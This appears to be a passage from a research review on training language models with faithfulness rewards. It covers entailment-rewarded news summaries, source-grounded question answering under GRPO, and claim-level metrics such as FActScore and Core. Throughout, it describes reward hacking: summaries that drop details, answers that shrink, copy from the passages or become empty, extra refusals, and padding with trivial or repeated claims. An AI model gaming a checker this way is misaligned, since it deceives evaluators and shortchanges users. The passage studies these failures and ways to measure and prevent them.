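To find out how summaries began to pass the entailment check, Roit and colleagues generated a new summary of each of 200 articles after every 4,000 training steps. They selected 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed from one summary to the next. Most changed only once, from not entailed to entailed. The differences between summaries were easy to see because this analysis used the heavier penalty and the main verb and main participants usually stayed the same.

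| Change to the summary | Cases out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Dropped a detail, such as a place, time or cause | 27 |
| Changed the main claim | 16 |
| Replaced a detail with a broader description | 13 |
| Replaced one detail with another | 8 |

Some summaries changed in more than one way, so the categories overlap. Between 27 and 40 of the 60 summaries therefore said less, because they dropped a detail or replaced one with something broader.

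In one example, an early summary reported two arrests on suspicion of manslaughter over the death of a three-year-old boy at a water park. The later version kept the arrests and the death but left out the suspected crime and changed the boy's age to four. Removing the suspected crime was right if the article doesn't mention it, but otherwise the new summary omits one of the most important facts in the story. Roit and colleagues classify the case as an omission, but the new age could have changed the verdict.

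Another early summary said two astronauts had landed in Florida after a year on the International Space Station. The later summary said they had "returned to Earth". This weaker claim would be correct wherever they landed, so the model could pass the check without identifying the right landing site.

In a third case, a report that Afghan forces had repelled a Taliban advance on the city of Kunduz became a report that they had been battling the Taliban there. The broader wording omits who was winning.

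Other changes didn't make the summary vaguer. One summary originally quoted a Nigerian official's claim that the militant group Boko Haram was no longer a threat. The new version reported a denial that the group was behind a mosque attack, which is a different claim but just as specific. So the policy sometimes learned to write a better-supported statement instead of a safer version of the same one.

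### What the human raters found

Roit and colleagues asked trained raters to judge summaries of 100 XSum articles. Three raters answered four yes-or-no questions about each summary and were told to answer no for even a slight flaw. Nearly all summaries were comprehensible. The table gives the percentage of yes answers to the other three questions.

| Summaries | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
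|---|---|---|---|
| XSum references | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Filtered training data | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| Entailment reward, heavier penalty | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| Entailment reward, light penalty | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |

Attribution means that the article supports everything in the summary. Training with the light penalty doubled the attribution score, a gain of 29 points, close to the 31-point gain the classifier measured on the full test set. The model trained this way also scored best for salience and conciseness. Its salience score rose by 16 points, when it should have fallen if the model had been avoiding errors by writing empty sentences.

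The published margins of error, about five points either way, treat the three ratings of each summary as independent. People reading the same summary tend to agree, so the true margins are wider. If each set of three ratings is counted as one, the light penalty's salience gain is still larger than chance would easily explain, but the heavier penalty's nine-point gain is not.

The heavier penalty also looks less attractive in the ratings. It achieved only 40% of the light penalty's gain in attribution, with 39% of the shortening. In the classifier's scores, its share of the gain had been larger than its share of the shortening.

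The ratings are only partial evidence against the omission worry. For salience, raters judged whether the summary captured the article's main idea, which the guidelines defined as a fact or theme central to its discussion. A summary that left out the central point should fail, but raters weren't asked whether anything else important was missing. A rater could reasonably accept the summary of the water park story that omits the suspected crime, because it still includes the death and the arrests.

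For conciseness, raters judged whether the summary contained only necessary details and important information, and they were to answer no if they found any detail that wasn't central. Cutting a secondary fact can therefore improve a summary's conciseness score, and it can't lower the score for conciseness or attribution. None of the questions let raters mark a summary down for leaving out a useful secondary fact, such as when or where something happened.

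Better accuracy may also have raised the salience scores. Under the guidelines, raters had to fail a summary on both attribution and main idea if it got key details so wrong that the main idea was lost. Correcting such an error improves both scores without adding information. Readers benefit, but the higher salience scores don't show that the summaries covered more of the article.

A rough calculation suggests that readers got more reliable information overall. Multiplying average length by the attribution rate gives the average number of tokens per summary in fully supported sentences, which rises from 5.9 for the supervised model to 10.0 with the light penalty. The calculation treats supported summaries as average in length and excludes the accurate parts of flawed ones, so it probably exaggerates the improvement. Roit and colleagues didn't count how many of the articles' important facts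 appeared in each set of summaries, which would settle the matter.

The classifier passed 94.7% of the light-penalty summaries, but a majority of raters found unsupported content in 39 of the 100 they rated. In 28 of these, the problem was a small invention, usually a name, number, place or job title that the article didn't contain. The classifier had passed most of them. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on facts learned in training, and so counted a true job title as supported even when the article never mentioned it.

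The reward thus encouraged the model to drop details that the classifier labeled as unsupported, even if the source did support them. It did not discourage unsupported details that the classifier failed to catch.

### Why cutting details can help on XSum

Each reference summary in XSum is the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the rest of the article serves as the source. The opening sentence wasn't written to summarize the rest. Journalists often don't repeat the names, dates and background they put in it, so much of it has no support in the source.

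This is why the references had the lowest attribution score in the table, at 23.6%. The 2020 study *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* had found almost the same result with different annotators and 500 articles, where 76.9% of the references contained unsupported material. Of all the references, 73.1% included information from outside the article, and 7.4% misrepresented something in it.

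The journalists' additions were presumably true, because the writers knew the story. A model trained to imitate them learns to add names and dates the article doesn't give, but it has to guess them. In the same study, annotators checked unsupported summaries against Wikipedia and web searches, and found that more than 90% of the unsupported material from the best model tested was false.

Deleting details from such a model's output will therefore remove many more errors than facts. The supervised T5 had learned from the same references, and raters found only 27.3% of its summaries fully supported, which is probably why the shorter summaries were better. The same explanation fits the small change on TL;DR, where the supervised model rarely failed the entailment check.

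Shortening the summaries wouldn't have been enough by itself. *mFACE* (2022), a study of multilingual summarization, used an NLI model to filter training data. The best model trained on the filtered data wrote slightly shorter summaries than a model trained without filtering (length ratios of 0.87 and 0.93), and human raters found them better supported and more informative. Another model wrote even shorter summaries (0.81) but did worse than the filtered model on both measures.

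The poor references also make the fall in ROUGE hard to interpret, because a model scores higher when it guesses their unsupported details. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) compared several systems on XSum and found that those with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to get lower human ratings for faithfulness. When the researchers replaced the references with new ones by freelance writers, the relationship became much more positive. A loss of 3.5 ROUGE-1 points on XSum is therefore weak evidence that the summaries got worse.

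Unsupported material is sometimes welcome, however. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) point out that human writers often add background on purpose to help the reader. Human-written references for a set of science news summaries scored below the average of five language models when the check used only the source document. Their scores recovered when the check also used outside knowledge. An entailment reward checks only against the source, so it discourages true, helpful context as much as invented context.

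A KL penalty normally preserves the anchor model's good behavior, but on XSum the anchor had learned to add unsupported details. Staying close to it preserved length and ROUGE but also many of the errors, and the raters preferred the light penalty on all three questions. *Wrong the Same Way* similarly concludes, from a different kind of task, that a KL penalty helps only when the starting model's mix of acceptable outputs is better than the mix that training would reach.

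### The collapse of the smallest model

The results so far come from models with 11 billion parameters. Roit and colleagues also trained models with 220 million and 770 million parameters, using the heavier-penalty setting for all three sizes. Entailment rose substantially at every size. The two larger models wrote summaries of nearly the same length as before, but the smallest model's summaries shrank to about half the length of the references. Roit and colleagues call this reward hacking.

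They offer two explanations. A larger policy may simply be better at finding wording that is well supported and still reads like a normal summary. Or the cause may be the anchor, which was the same size as the policy in each run. A larger anchor may assign a lower probability to uninformative summaries, which would increase the penalty for writing them.

Under the formula for the best policy, a weaker anchor could make the trimmed sentence the more likely one. In the earlier example, the anchor was 50 times as likely to produce the detailed sentence as the trimmed one, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ the detailed sentence remained more likely. If the anchor were only five times as likely to produce it, the same factor of 13 would make the trimmed sentence more than twice as likely as the detailed one.

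Roit and colleagues didn't test the explanations separately. One way to do so would be to train the small policy with the large model as its anchor. The training settings may also be a cause, since they were the same for every size and may not have suited the smallest model.

The conditions of the collapse are also unclear. Roit and colleagues place it in the heavier-penalty setting, which already had a temperature of 0.3. Elsewhere they say they used that temperature for the small model because its training had been unstable. In those results, which they label as light-penalty, the small model's summaries shortened from 20.5 to 17.7 tokens, about the same length as the large model's. The small model could evidently avoid the collapse under some settings.

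A larger model doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that a nine-billion-parameter model's answers to questions still got shorter under a KL penalty.

Later work suggests that the training method matters as well as model size. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, first used faithfulness scores directly as rewards, but the summarizer often lost abilities it already had unless both it and the scorer were large. They then switched to training on pairs of summaries. For each article, the model wrote two similar summaries, and two automatic scorers compared them. If both scorers rated the same summary as more faithful, training made that summary more likely and the other less likely.

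This method raised the AlignScore of a model with only 406 million parameters from 61.9 to 86.6 on XSum. AlignScore is also based on entailment, but it wasn't one of the two scorers. Ye and colleagues report no collapse at any size. One likely reason is that the two summaries in each pair were nearly identical, so the model had few chances to learn that much shorter summaries score better.

The milder problem of dropped details remained. Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare summaries from four models before and after this training, on two datasets. It preferred the earlier summaries in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly because they contained more detail. Ye and colleagues had told it to look for summaries that were "not overly specific" and to choose the more faithful one if neither was good, which should have favored the later summaries. They consider some of the lost details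 unnecessary, and Roit and colleagues' raters might have agreed, because their conciseness question defined any detail that wasn't central as a flaw.

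## Source-grounded answers that shrank from 74 words to 14 (2026)

An answer of several sentences has more room to shrink than a one-sentence news summary. In October 2026, Pham and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model to answer questions from supplied passages, and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that the passages support. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100. The average answer fell from 74 words to 14, most of them copied from the passages, and the answers contained about two fifths fewer of the requested facts. With a KL penalty, the answers kept most of their length and facts, but the model declined more questions. A new reward that scores each sentence separately reduced both copying and refusals, but added few facts that the model wasn't already giving.

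### The task, the reward and the checker

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search tool finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Llama models, with three to nine billion parameters, for this task on 3,689 questions. They prompted the models to answer completely and in their own words, using only the passages, and to say so if the passages didn't contain the answer.

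Most of the questions came from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with more than one right answer. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that asks when the US broke away from England. A good reply gives both the declaration of independence in 1776 and the Treaty of Paris in 1783. ASQA lists the short answers a full reply should contain, and exact match is the share of these answers that appear word for word in the model's text. Exact match therefore measures coverage directly, which nobody did for Google's summarizer.

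The reward for an answer $y$, $R(y)$, is the share of its sentences that a checker model gives at least a 0.5 probability of being supported by the passages. The checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, belongs to a family of small fact-checking models that began with *MiniCheck* (2024), whose 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. The low cost matters because each training run scores about 30,000 answers, sentence by sentence.

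Two more tests show what kind of sentence earns the reward. A sentence is copied if at least half of its words fall inside a run of five or more words that also appears in the passages. Otherwise it is authored. An authored sentence is vacuous if the checker still passes it when the question replaces the passages. For example, "Game of Thrones is a series" would be a vacuous answer to "What kind of series is Game of Thrones?" Pham and colleagues call an authored sentence grounded if the passages support it and it isn't vacuous.

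### Shorter answers first, then copied ones

The table shows results for the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on ASQA's evaluation questions. The vacuous column gives vacuous sentences as a percentage of supported authored sentences. A refusal is an answer in which every sentence declines to answer.

| Training | Reward | Words | Copied words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
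| None | 87.1 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Under plain GRPO, the answers shrank within the first quarter of training, and the copied share passed 70% by the midpoint. The share rose because the model cut its own text more sharply than the text it copied. Multiplying average length by the copied share gives about 29 copied words per answer before training and 10 afterwards, while the remaining words fell from about 45 to 4. By the end, 81% of answers contained no sentence of the model's own, up from 15%.

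The shortened responses kept 61% of the listed answers in 19% of the words, which means much of the deleted text was dispensable. But when a question has several right answers, a single copied sentence will often give only one and leave the reader unaware of the others.

The length bias that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes in GRPO's original formula probably isn't what caused the answers to shrink, because Pham and colleagues averaged the loss over tokens instead of dividing each answer's contribution by its length. The reward alone is enough incentive to drop doubtful sentences.

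The incentive to copy follows from a simple formula. Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of its copied and authored sentences that pass the check. Then

$$R(y) = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

Before training, the checker rejected 4.2% of the model's copied sentences on ASQA and 15.3% of its authored ones. Replacing one authored sentence with a copied one in a five-sentence answer therefore raises the expected reward by 0.11/5, or about 0.02. At those rates, an answer of only copied sentences would score about 0.96. The trained model reached 0.989, so it must also have learned to choose sentences that the checker was especially unlikely to reject.

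Giving copied sentences more trust, as the checker does, is justified. In RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported parts of model answers, 1.9% of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recommends copying as a way to reduce unfaithful answers. The researchers used 365 examples to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer answers that quote the source. Its accuracy reached 92.8% on a test where the supplied text contradicts what the model has learned, compared with 80.2% for the next-best method. But they also screened their training examples for relevance to the question, and a reward for faithfulness alone doesn't check relevance.

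Without one, copied text often fails to answer the question. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found a correlation of −0.96 between how often a search engine's citations supported its statements and how useful people found its answers. Bing Chat had the best-supported citations and the lowest usefulness, because it often copied irrelevant statements from web pages. Gao and colleagues had also tried answering with the first two sentences of the top search result, much like the shortcut GRPO found. This scored almost perfectly on citations but covered few of the listed answers.

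A model can also earn a near-perfect reward by writing empty sentences instead of copying. When Pham and colleagues ran plain GRPO on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, its copied share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and it settled on sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its answers averaged 7.6 words and earned a reward of 99.8, while exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. The vacuity test flagged only 59% of its supported authored sentences, although nearly all of them must have been useless to the reader. An empty sentence can pass the test because, for example, a question about who sang a song doesn't strictly entail that anyone released it.

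Pham and colleagues report only one plain GRPO run for each of these two models, but a separate experiment also found that answers covered less. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B only when its answer contained no unsupported sentence. On FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of questions about supplied documents, the share of fully supported answers rose from 45.7% to 85.5%, according to one of their two judges. The number of factual sentences per answer fell from 9.7 to 4.6, and the score for covering a checklist of key points fell from 0.65 to 0.46. A second model's answers shrank so much within a few training steps that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers.

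### What the KL penalty preserved

With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, the Qwen model's answers averaged 60 words and exact match was 41.8. The vacuous share of supported authored sentences was 28.5%, seven points above the untrained model's 21.5%. Plain GRPO's share was lower, at 18.1%, but comparing the two trained models is misleading because 81% of plain GRPO's answers had no authored sentences, so its figure covers only the small remainder.

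Most of that rise probably comes from refusals, which went from 6.1% to 14.7% of answers. A statement that the passages don't contain the answer gives no information about the subject, and the vacuity test seems to classify it as vacuous. On ELI5, a set of questions from Reddit, the model trained with both penalties refused 95.4% of the time, and 95.2% of its supported authored sentences were vacuous.

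Refusals may also explain much of the fall in exact match. If the model had answered the extra questions it refused, and had given an average share of the listed answers, exact match would have been about 3.9 points higher, slightly more than the whole drop of 3.7. The refused questions were probably harder than average, so the true effect is likely to be smaller.

A KL penalty does little to prevent this, because the anchor model already refuses some questions. Under the standard formula, making a refusal 2.4 times as likely adds a penalty of $0.04 \times \ln 2.4$, or about 0.035, while one unsupported sentence in a five-sentence answer lowers the reward by 0.2. The penalty is much larger for text the anchor would rarely write, such as a one-line answer, than for a familiar kind of answer that conveys nothing.

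Some of these refusals were correct, because the prompt asked the model to refuse when the passages lacked the answer. On ELI5, the judge model found that the passages answered only 248 of 1,000 questions. Across all models and datasets, 79% of the refusals after KL-penalized training were on questions that the passages didn't answer, compared with 85% before training. Most of the extra refusals therefore seem to have followed the instructions, even if they lowered average length and raised the vacuous share.

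The copy penalty had a worse effect. Pham and colleagues reduced the reward in proportion to the copied share of the answer, by just enough to cancel the advantage of a copied sentence over one the model wrote itself. The Qwen model then copied much less, but it refused 64.5% of ASQA questions, and exact match fell to 20.2. Across all models and datasets, 47% of the refusals under this penalty were on questions that the passages answered at least in part. The average faithfulness reward on ASQA was still 92.0. Even if every other answer had scored 100, the refusals would have had to average about 88, so the checker must have counted most of them as supported.

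On the smaller Llama model, the KL penalty did preserve answer length, but the content changed. Averaged over five datasets, answers went from 53 words to 51, while the copied share rose from 40% to 49% and the number of supported authored sentences fell slightly.

Pham and colleagues tested only one value of $\beta$. They argue that no value would remove the shortcuts, because a stronger penalty reduces both the gain in reward and the shortcuts. But the size of the shortcuts also matters, and it differed a lot between Google's two penalty settings.

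### One advantage for a whole answer

GRPO also gives every word in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group of two answers. The first has three supported sentences, one of them copied, so its reward is 1. The second has two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence, so its reward is 2/3. The rewards have a mean of 5/6 and a standard deviation of 1/6, so the first answer gets an advantage of +1 and the second gets −1.

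Training therefore makes the copied sentence in the first answer more likely and the two grounded sentences in the second less likely. It would reinforce an empty sentence in place of the copied one in the same way. If the second answer left out its unsupported sentence, its reward would rise to 1 as well, so the model can improve its score by writing less.

To see how often this happens, Pham and colleagues computed GRPO's advantages for about 150,000 sentences that the models wrote before training. Many answers had exactly the average reward for their group, so GRPO would have left their sentences alone. Among the sentences it would have changed, it would have made the following shares more likely:

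| Kind of sentence | Share made more likely |
|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.5% |
| Copied | 72.0% |
| Vacuous | 58.8% |
| Authored but unsupported | 20.7% |

GRPO discourages most unsupported sentences, even though it assigns only one advantage to each answer. It barely distinguishes copied sentences from grounded ones, partly because the reward counts both as successes.

### Giving each sentence its own credit

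The proposed method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the advantage. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question, and the program splits them into sentences.
2. Copied sentences and vacuous sentences get zero credit.
3. Every other sentence gets credit according to the checker's probability $p$ that the passages support it. The credit is zero if $p$ is at most 0.5, and $1 + \log_2 p$ above that. A probability of 0.7 earns 0.49, 0.9 earns 0.85, and 1 earns full credit.
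4. The program applies GRPO's advantage formula to sentences instead of answers, comparing each sentence's credit with those of all sentences in the eight answers. Every word in a sentence gets that sentence's advantage.

In the example with two answers, suppose the checker's confidence in the grounded sentences is 100% and none of those sentences is vacuous. Each answer then has two sentences with a credit of 1 and one with a credit of 0, so the average is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47.

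| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, each grounded sentence | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| First answer, copied sentence | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| Second answer, each grounded sentence | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Second answer, unsupported sentence | −1.0 | −1.4 |

The grounded sentences now get the same positive advantage in both answers. Omitting the unsupported sentence no longer raises the advantage of the sentences around it. Dropping it from the second answer would raise the average credit to 0.8 and lower the advantage of each grounded sentence from 0.7 to 0.5.

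Rewarding sentences separately is an older idea. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gave a factuality reward after each sentence, but also scored the finished answer for missing information. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that rewards each step of an output and sets a word's advantage to the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that follow. Under ASC, a sentence gets only its own credit, and nothing scores the answer as a whole. Two well-supported sentences that leave out half the answer therefore get the same credit per sentence as six that cover everything.

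### Results and ablations

On ASQA, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ASC wrote 81 words per answer, up from 73 before training. The copied share fell from 39% to 29% and the vacuous share from 22.5% to 10.9%. Exact match was 44.9, compared with 45.5 before training.

Pham and colleagues evaluated all four models on five datasets, three of which they hadn't used for training. A separate judge model, Gemma-4-31B, checked for authored sentences that the passages didn't support. The error rate fell in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%. Human annotators found a smaller improvement. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they checked one authored sentence from before training and one from after. The unsupported share fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, a drop of about a quarter.

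They also changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows the results for the larger Qwen model, averaged over the five datasets.

| Training signal | Error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| ASC without the copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| ASC without the vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
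| ASC with one advantage per answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Support reward for each sentence, no other tests | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% |

The last two rows help separate the effects of the two changes. Scoring sentences individually, without the copy and vacuity tests, left copying slightly above its starting level and hardly reduced the vacuous share. With both tests but one advantage per answer, copying and vacuity still fell below their starting levels, and the model wrote more supported sentences than any other version. The definition of a successful sentence therefore seems to matter more for preventing shortcuts than how GRPO assigns credit. Comparing sentences individually mainly improved accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the version with one advantage per answer summed the credits, which also rewards longer answers.

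The last row isn't a full test of the older method either. Pham and colleagues modeled it on the factuality reward that Wu and colleagues used, but left out Wu's reward for complete information.

### Whether the missing facts came back

ASC avoided the large loss of coverage seen under plain GRPO but improved little on the untrained models. For all four models, exact match on ASQA stayed within one point of its starting value. For three datasets, Pham and colleagues also had the judge divide the reference answers into key points and count how many each model's answers conveyed.

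| Training | Key points covered |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 42.0% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 31.4% |
| Support reward for each sentence | 45.1% |
| ASC | 46.8% |

About 85% of ASC's gain comes from one dataset, ClapNQ, where each question has a single passage that contains the answer. Coverage rose by an average of less than a point on ASQA and hardly changed on ELI5.

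A 46% increase in supported authored sentences thus brought only 4% more key points. Some of the new sentences replaced copied ones with the same facts. Others contained facts that the question didn't call for. One ClapNQ question asks for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, and the passage says that the state doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery. The model trained with the KL penalty declined to answer. The ASC model gave the state rule and the federal withholding rates, then added a long sentence about choosing between a cash payout and an annuity. ASC checks whether a sentence adds information beyond what is in the question, but not whether that information helps answer the question.

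This may be why comparisons of the answers showed little overall difference. Counting ties as half, ASC's answers won 51.0% of comparisons against the untrained models' answers with Gemma as the judge, and 49.1% with a second judge model. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, a difference that could be due to chance, and rated the other 41 as ties.

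ASC also nearly eliminated refusals, including correct ones. After training, the larger Qwen model refused only 0.3% of ELI5 questions, although the passages lacked a full answer to about three quarters of them. The trained models usually answered questions that the untrained models had rightly refused, and the judge preferred these answers to the refusals only 32.3% of the time. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for refusing when the passages don't contain the answer.

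## Trivial, vague and hedged claims that pass the check

A model can write a full-length text that contains little information, either by making statements that are true of nearly everyone or by qualifying its claims until nothing could refute them. Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write biographies out of lines such as "Song Kang has a name". It scored 82% for factual precision, while a much stronger model writing normally scored 54%. Filtering out trivial and repeated claims before the check cut GPT-2's score to below 1%.

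The evidence on hedging is weaker. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a study of image captions, halved the rate of hedging phrases with a penalty, but it doesn't show that training had caused the hedging.

### Why repetition earns a perfect score

FActScore, which scores biographies claim by claim, gives every claim equal weight, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version. A person's greatest achievement therefore counts the same as the fact that the person exists. If a biography makes ten claims and five are right, it scores 0.50. Adding ten claims that are certain to be right raises the score to 15/20, or 0.75, without correcting any of the five errors.

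Even a text without filler can score well while omitting the main event. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate paragraph about Mary I of England. It covers her parents, the annulment of their marriage and her removal from the line of succession, but not how she was restored to the succession and became queen.

The code that Min (2023) released for the metric includes a penalty for short outputs that isn't in the original definition. By default, it lowers the score of any text with fewer than ten claims, or about two sentences, so it penalizes one-line answers but not ordinary brevity. Biographies by Alpaca 65B, an early open model, averaged 17 claims, while those by Vicuna 13B averaged 51. Alpaca ranked higher because 56% of its claims passed the automatic check, compared with 47% of Vicuna's. But Alpaca's biographies averaged about 10 supported claims, while Vicuna's averaged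 about 24, or 18 if its refusals count as zero.

The penalty doesn't stop repetition either. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by writing "Biden is a human" ten times. Ten claims are just enough to avoid the penalty. The code extracts claims from a repeated sentence only once but counts them every time the sentence appears. Human annotators in the original study could mark claims as irrelevant, and the published totals show that irrelevant claims counted against the model. But "Biden is a human" is a true statement about Biden, so an annotator would have little reason to mark it irrelevant.

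Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of claims along with the score. This helps expose short answers, but repetition also raises the number.

### How Core selects claims

Core, the remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose, adds a step between splitting a text into claims and checking them. It selects the most informative set of claims that contains no repeats, and the metric then checks only that set. Let $x_i$ be 1 if Core keeps claim $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ measure how informative the claim is. Core solves

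$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ if either claim entails the other}, \qquad \sum_i e_i x_i \ \ge\ p \sum_i x_i .$$

The middle condition removes repeats, since two paraphrases entail each other. The last condition guards against mistakes in splitting sentences into claims. Here $e_i$ is 1 if the sentence that claim $i$ came from entails it, so at least a share $p$ of the selected claims must be faithful to the text.

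The weights depend on a list $H$ of statements that are true of almost any subject. For biographies, the list has nine entries, including "is a person", "breathes" and "somebody knows" the person. The weight of a claim $c$ is

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H),$$

so a claim is informative if it would be surprising to someone who knew only the statements on the list. A language model estimates the probability. At 0.95 the weight is 0.05, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. A separate NLI classifier looks for claims that the list already entails, and Core gives them slightly negative weights so that it never selects them.

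Core can keep at most one of the ten sentences in the Biden example because they entail one another, and it keeps none because "Biden is a person" is among them.

The weights also favor specific claims over weaker versions of them. Suppose the splitter produces the four claims about Michael Collins and Apollo 11, each weaker than the last, and the year in the first is wrong. An ordinary count would score the text three out of four, but Core would keep only the first, most specific claim and score the text zero out of one.

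Core prevents a text from earning credit by making contradictory guesses. A text that says a coin landed both heads and tails could score 50% if the scorer checks "heads" and "tails" separately. Core keeps the combined claim if it has more weight than its parts put together, which happens when it is less probable than the product of their probabilities. Landing both ways is nearly impossible, so Core keeps the combined claim and the text scores zero.

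The rule Core uses to discourage empty claims also strengthens the incentive to leave out uncertain ones. Suppose the model is sure of everything about Collins except the year, which it has a 60% chance of getting right. Including the year lowers the expected score for that sentence from 1 to 0.9 under the ordinary count, and from 1 to 0.6 under Core. Core also doesn't measure coverage, since the final score is still the share of the selected claims that are correct.

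### Scores with and without Core

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues needed texts that game the metric. They wrote summaries of five people by hand, some made up of trivial facts and others repeating a single easy fact. One says in twenty different ways that Adil Rami plays football. They gave these to Mistral-7B-Instruct as examples for writing many more, then trained both Mistral and GPT-2 on the results.

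The table shows the percentage of claims that passed the check. The medical scores come from SAFE, a similar metric that checks claims against web search results.

| Text | Biographies | With Core | Geography | With Core | Medical | With Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 | 79.9 | 78.3 | 83.4 | 71.3 |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0 | 36.2 | 86.7 | 53.7 | 83.6 | 4.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 | 84.9 | 32.7 | 87.3 | 1.8 |
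| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2 | 0.7 | 75.8 | 1.7 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 | 80.7 | 1.2 | 39.5 | 0.1 |

Without Core, Mistral scored higher in all three subjects when it wrote badly. GPT-2's repetitive biographies did poorly even on the original metric, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it. With Core, normal writing scored highest in every case and usually lost only a few points, though it lost twelve on the medical questions.

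In another test, the researchers changed about half of the correct claims in normal biographies into false ones, then added trivial or repetitive sentences at the end. Adding fewer than ten sentences typically raised a corrupted biography's score above the clean version's. With Core, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the clean ones.

These models learned to write badly by imitation, so the experiment shows that the metric rewards such text, but not that a model would learn to write it without examples. In Pham and colleagues' study, a Llama model did so through reinforcement learning, producing vacuous answers such as "A film was made."

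Jiang and colleagues also did not train a model to maximize a Core-adjusted score. A model trained this way could find claims that are almost certainly true but that the list doesn't anticipate, such as that a politician has given speeches. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core may not prevent every way of gaming the metric, and that it depends on how well its entailment models work.

### Comparing captions claim by claim

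A model can also make a claim safer by hedging it, which leaves the subject and most of the wording in place. *ClaimDiff-RL* took precautions against this when training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write detailed image captions, typically of 150 to 300 words.

The model first learned from captions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had written for two million images. Reinforcement learning then used GRPO on 10,000 images, with eight captions for each. Gemini also acted as the judge. It received the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption, and it worked in three steps:

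1. List the concrete differences between the captions, such as the color of an awning or the number of chairs.
2. Check each difference against the image. Either caption can be wrong, or both.
3. Label each caption's errors by severity: 1 for style, 2 for a missing detail and 3 for a false claim.

The three levels carry weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6. If $D$ is the number of differences, and $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the total weights of the policy's and the reference's errors, the main version of the reward is

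$$R = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{E_A - E_B}{1.6\,D}.$$

Suppose the judge finds five differences. The policy's caption makes one false claim and misses one detail, for an error total of 2.85, while the reference misses one detail, for 1.25. The gap is 1.6, so the reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.6/8, or 0.40. A caption with the same error total as the reference earns 0.50. Another version of the reward counts only the policy's errors.

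Unlike a precision score, this reward explicitly penalizes omissions. Raising the relative penalty for false claims led the model to leave out more facts. On 160 test images, a model trained with equal weights averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts per caption. The standard weights gave 1.60 and 0.76, and weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 gave 1.32 and 0.92.

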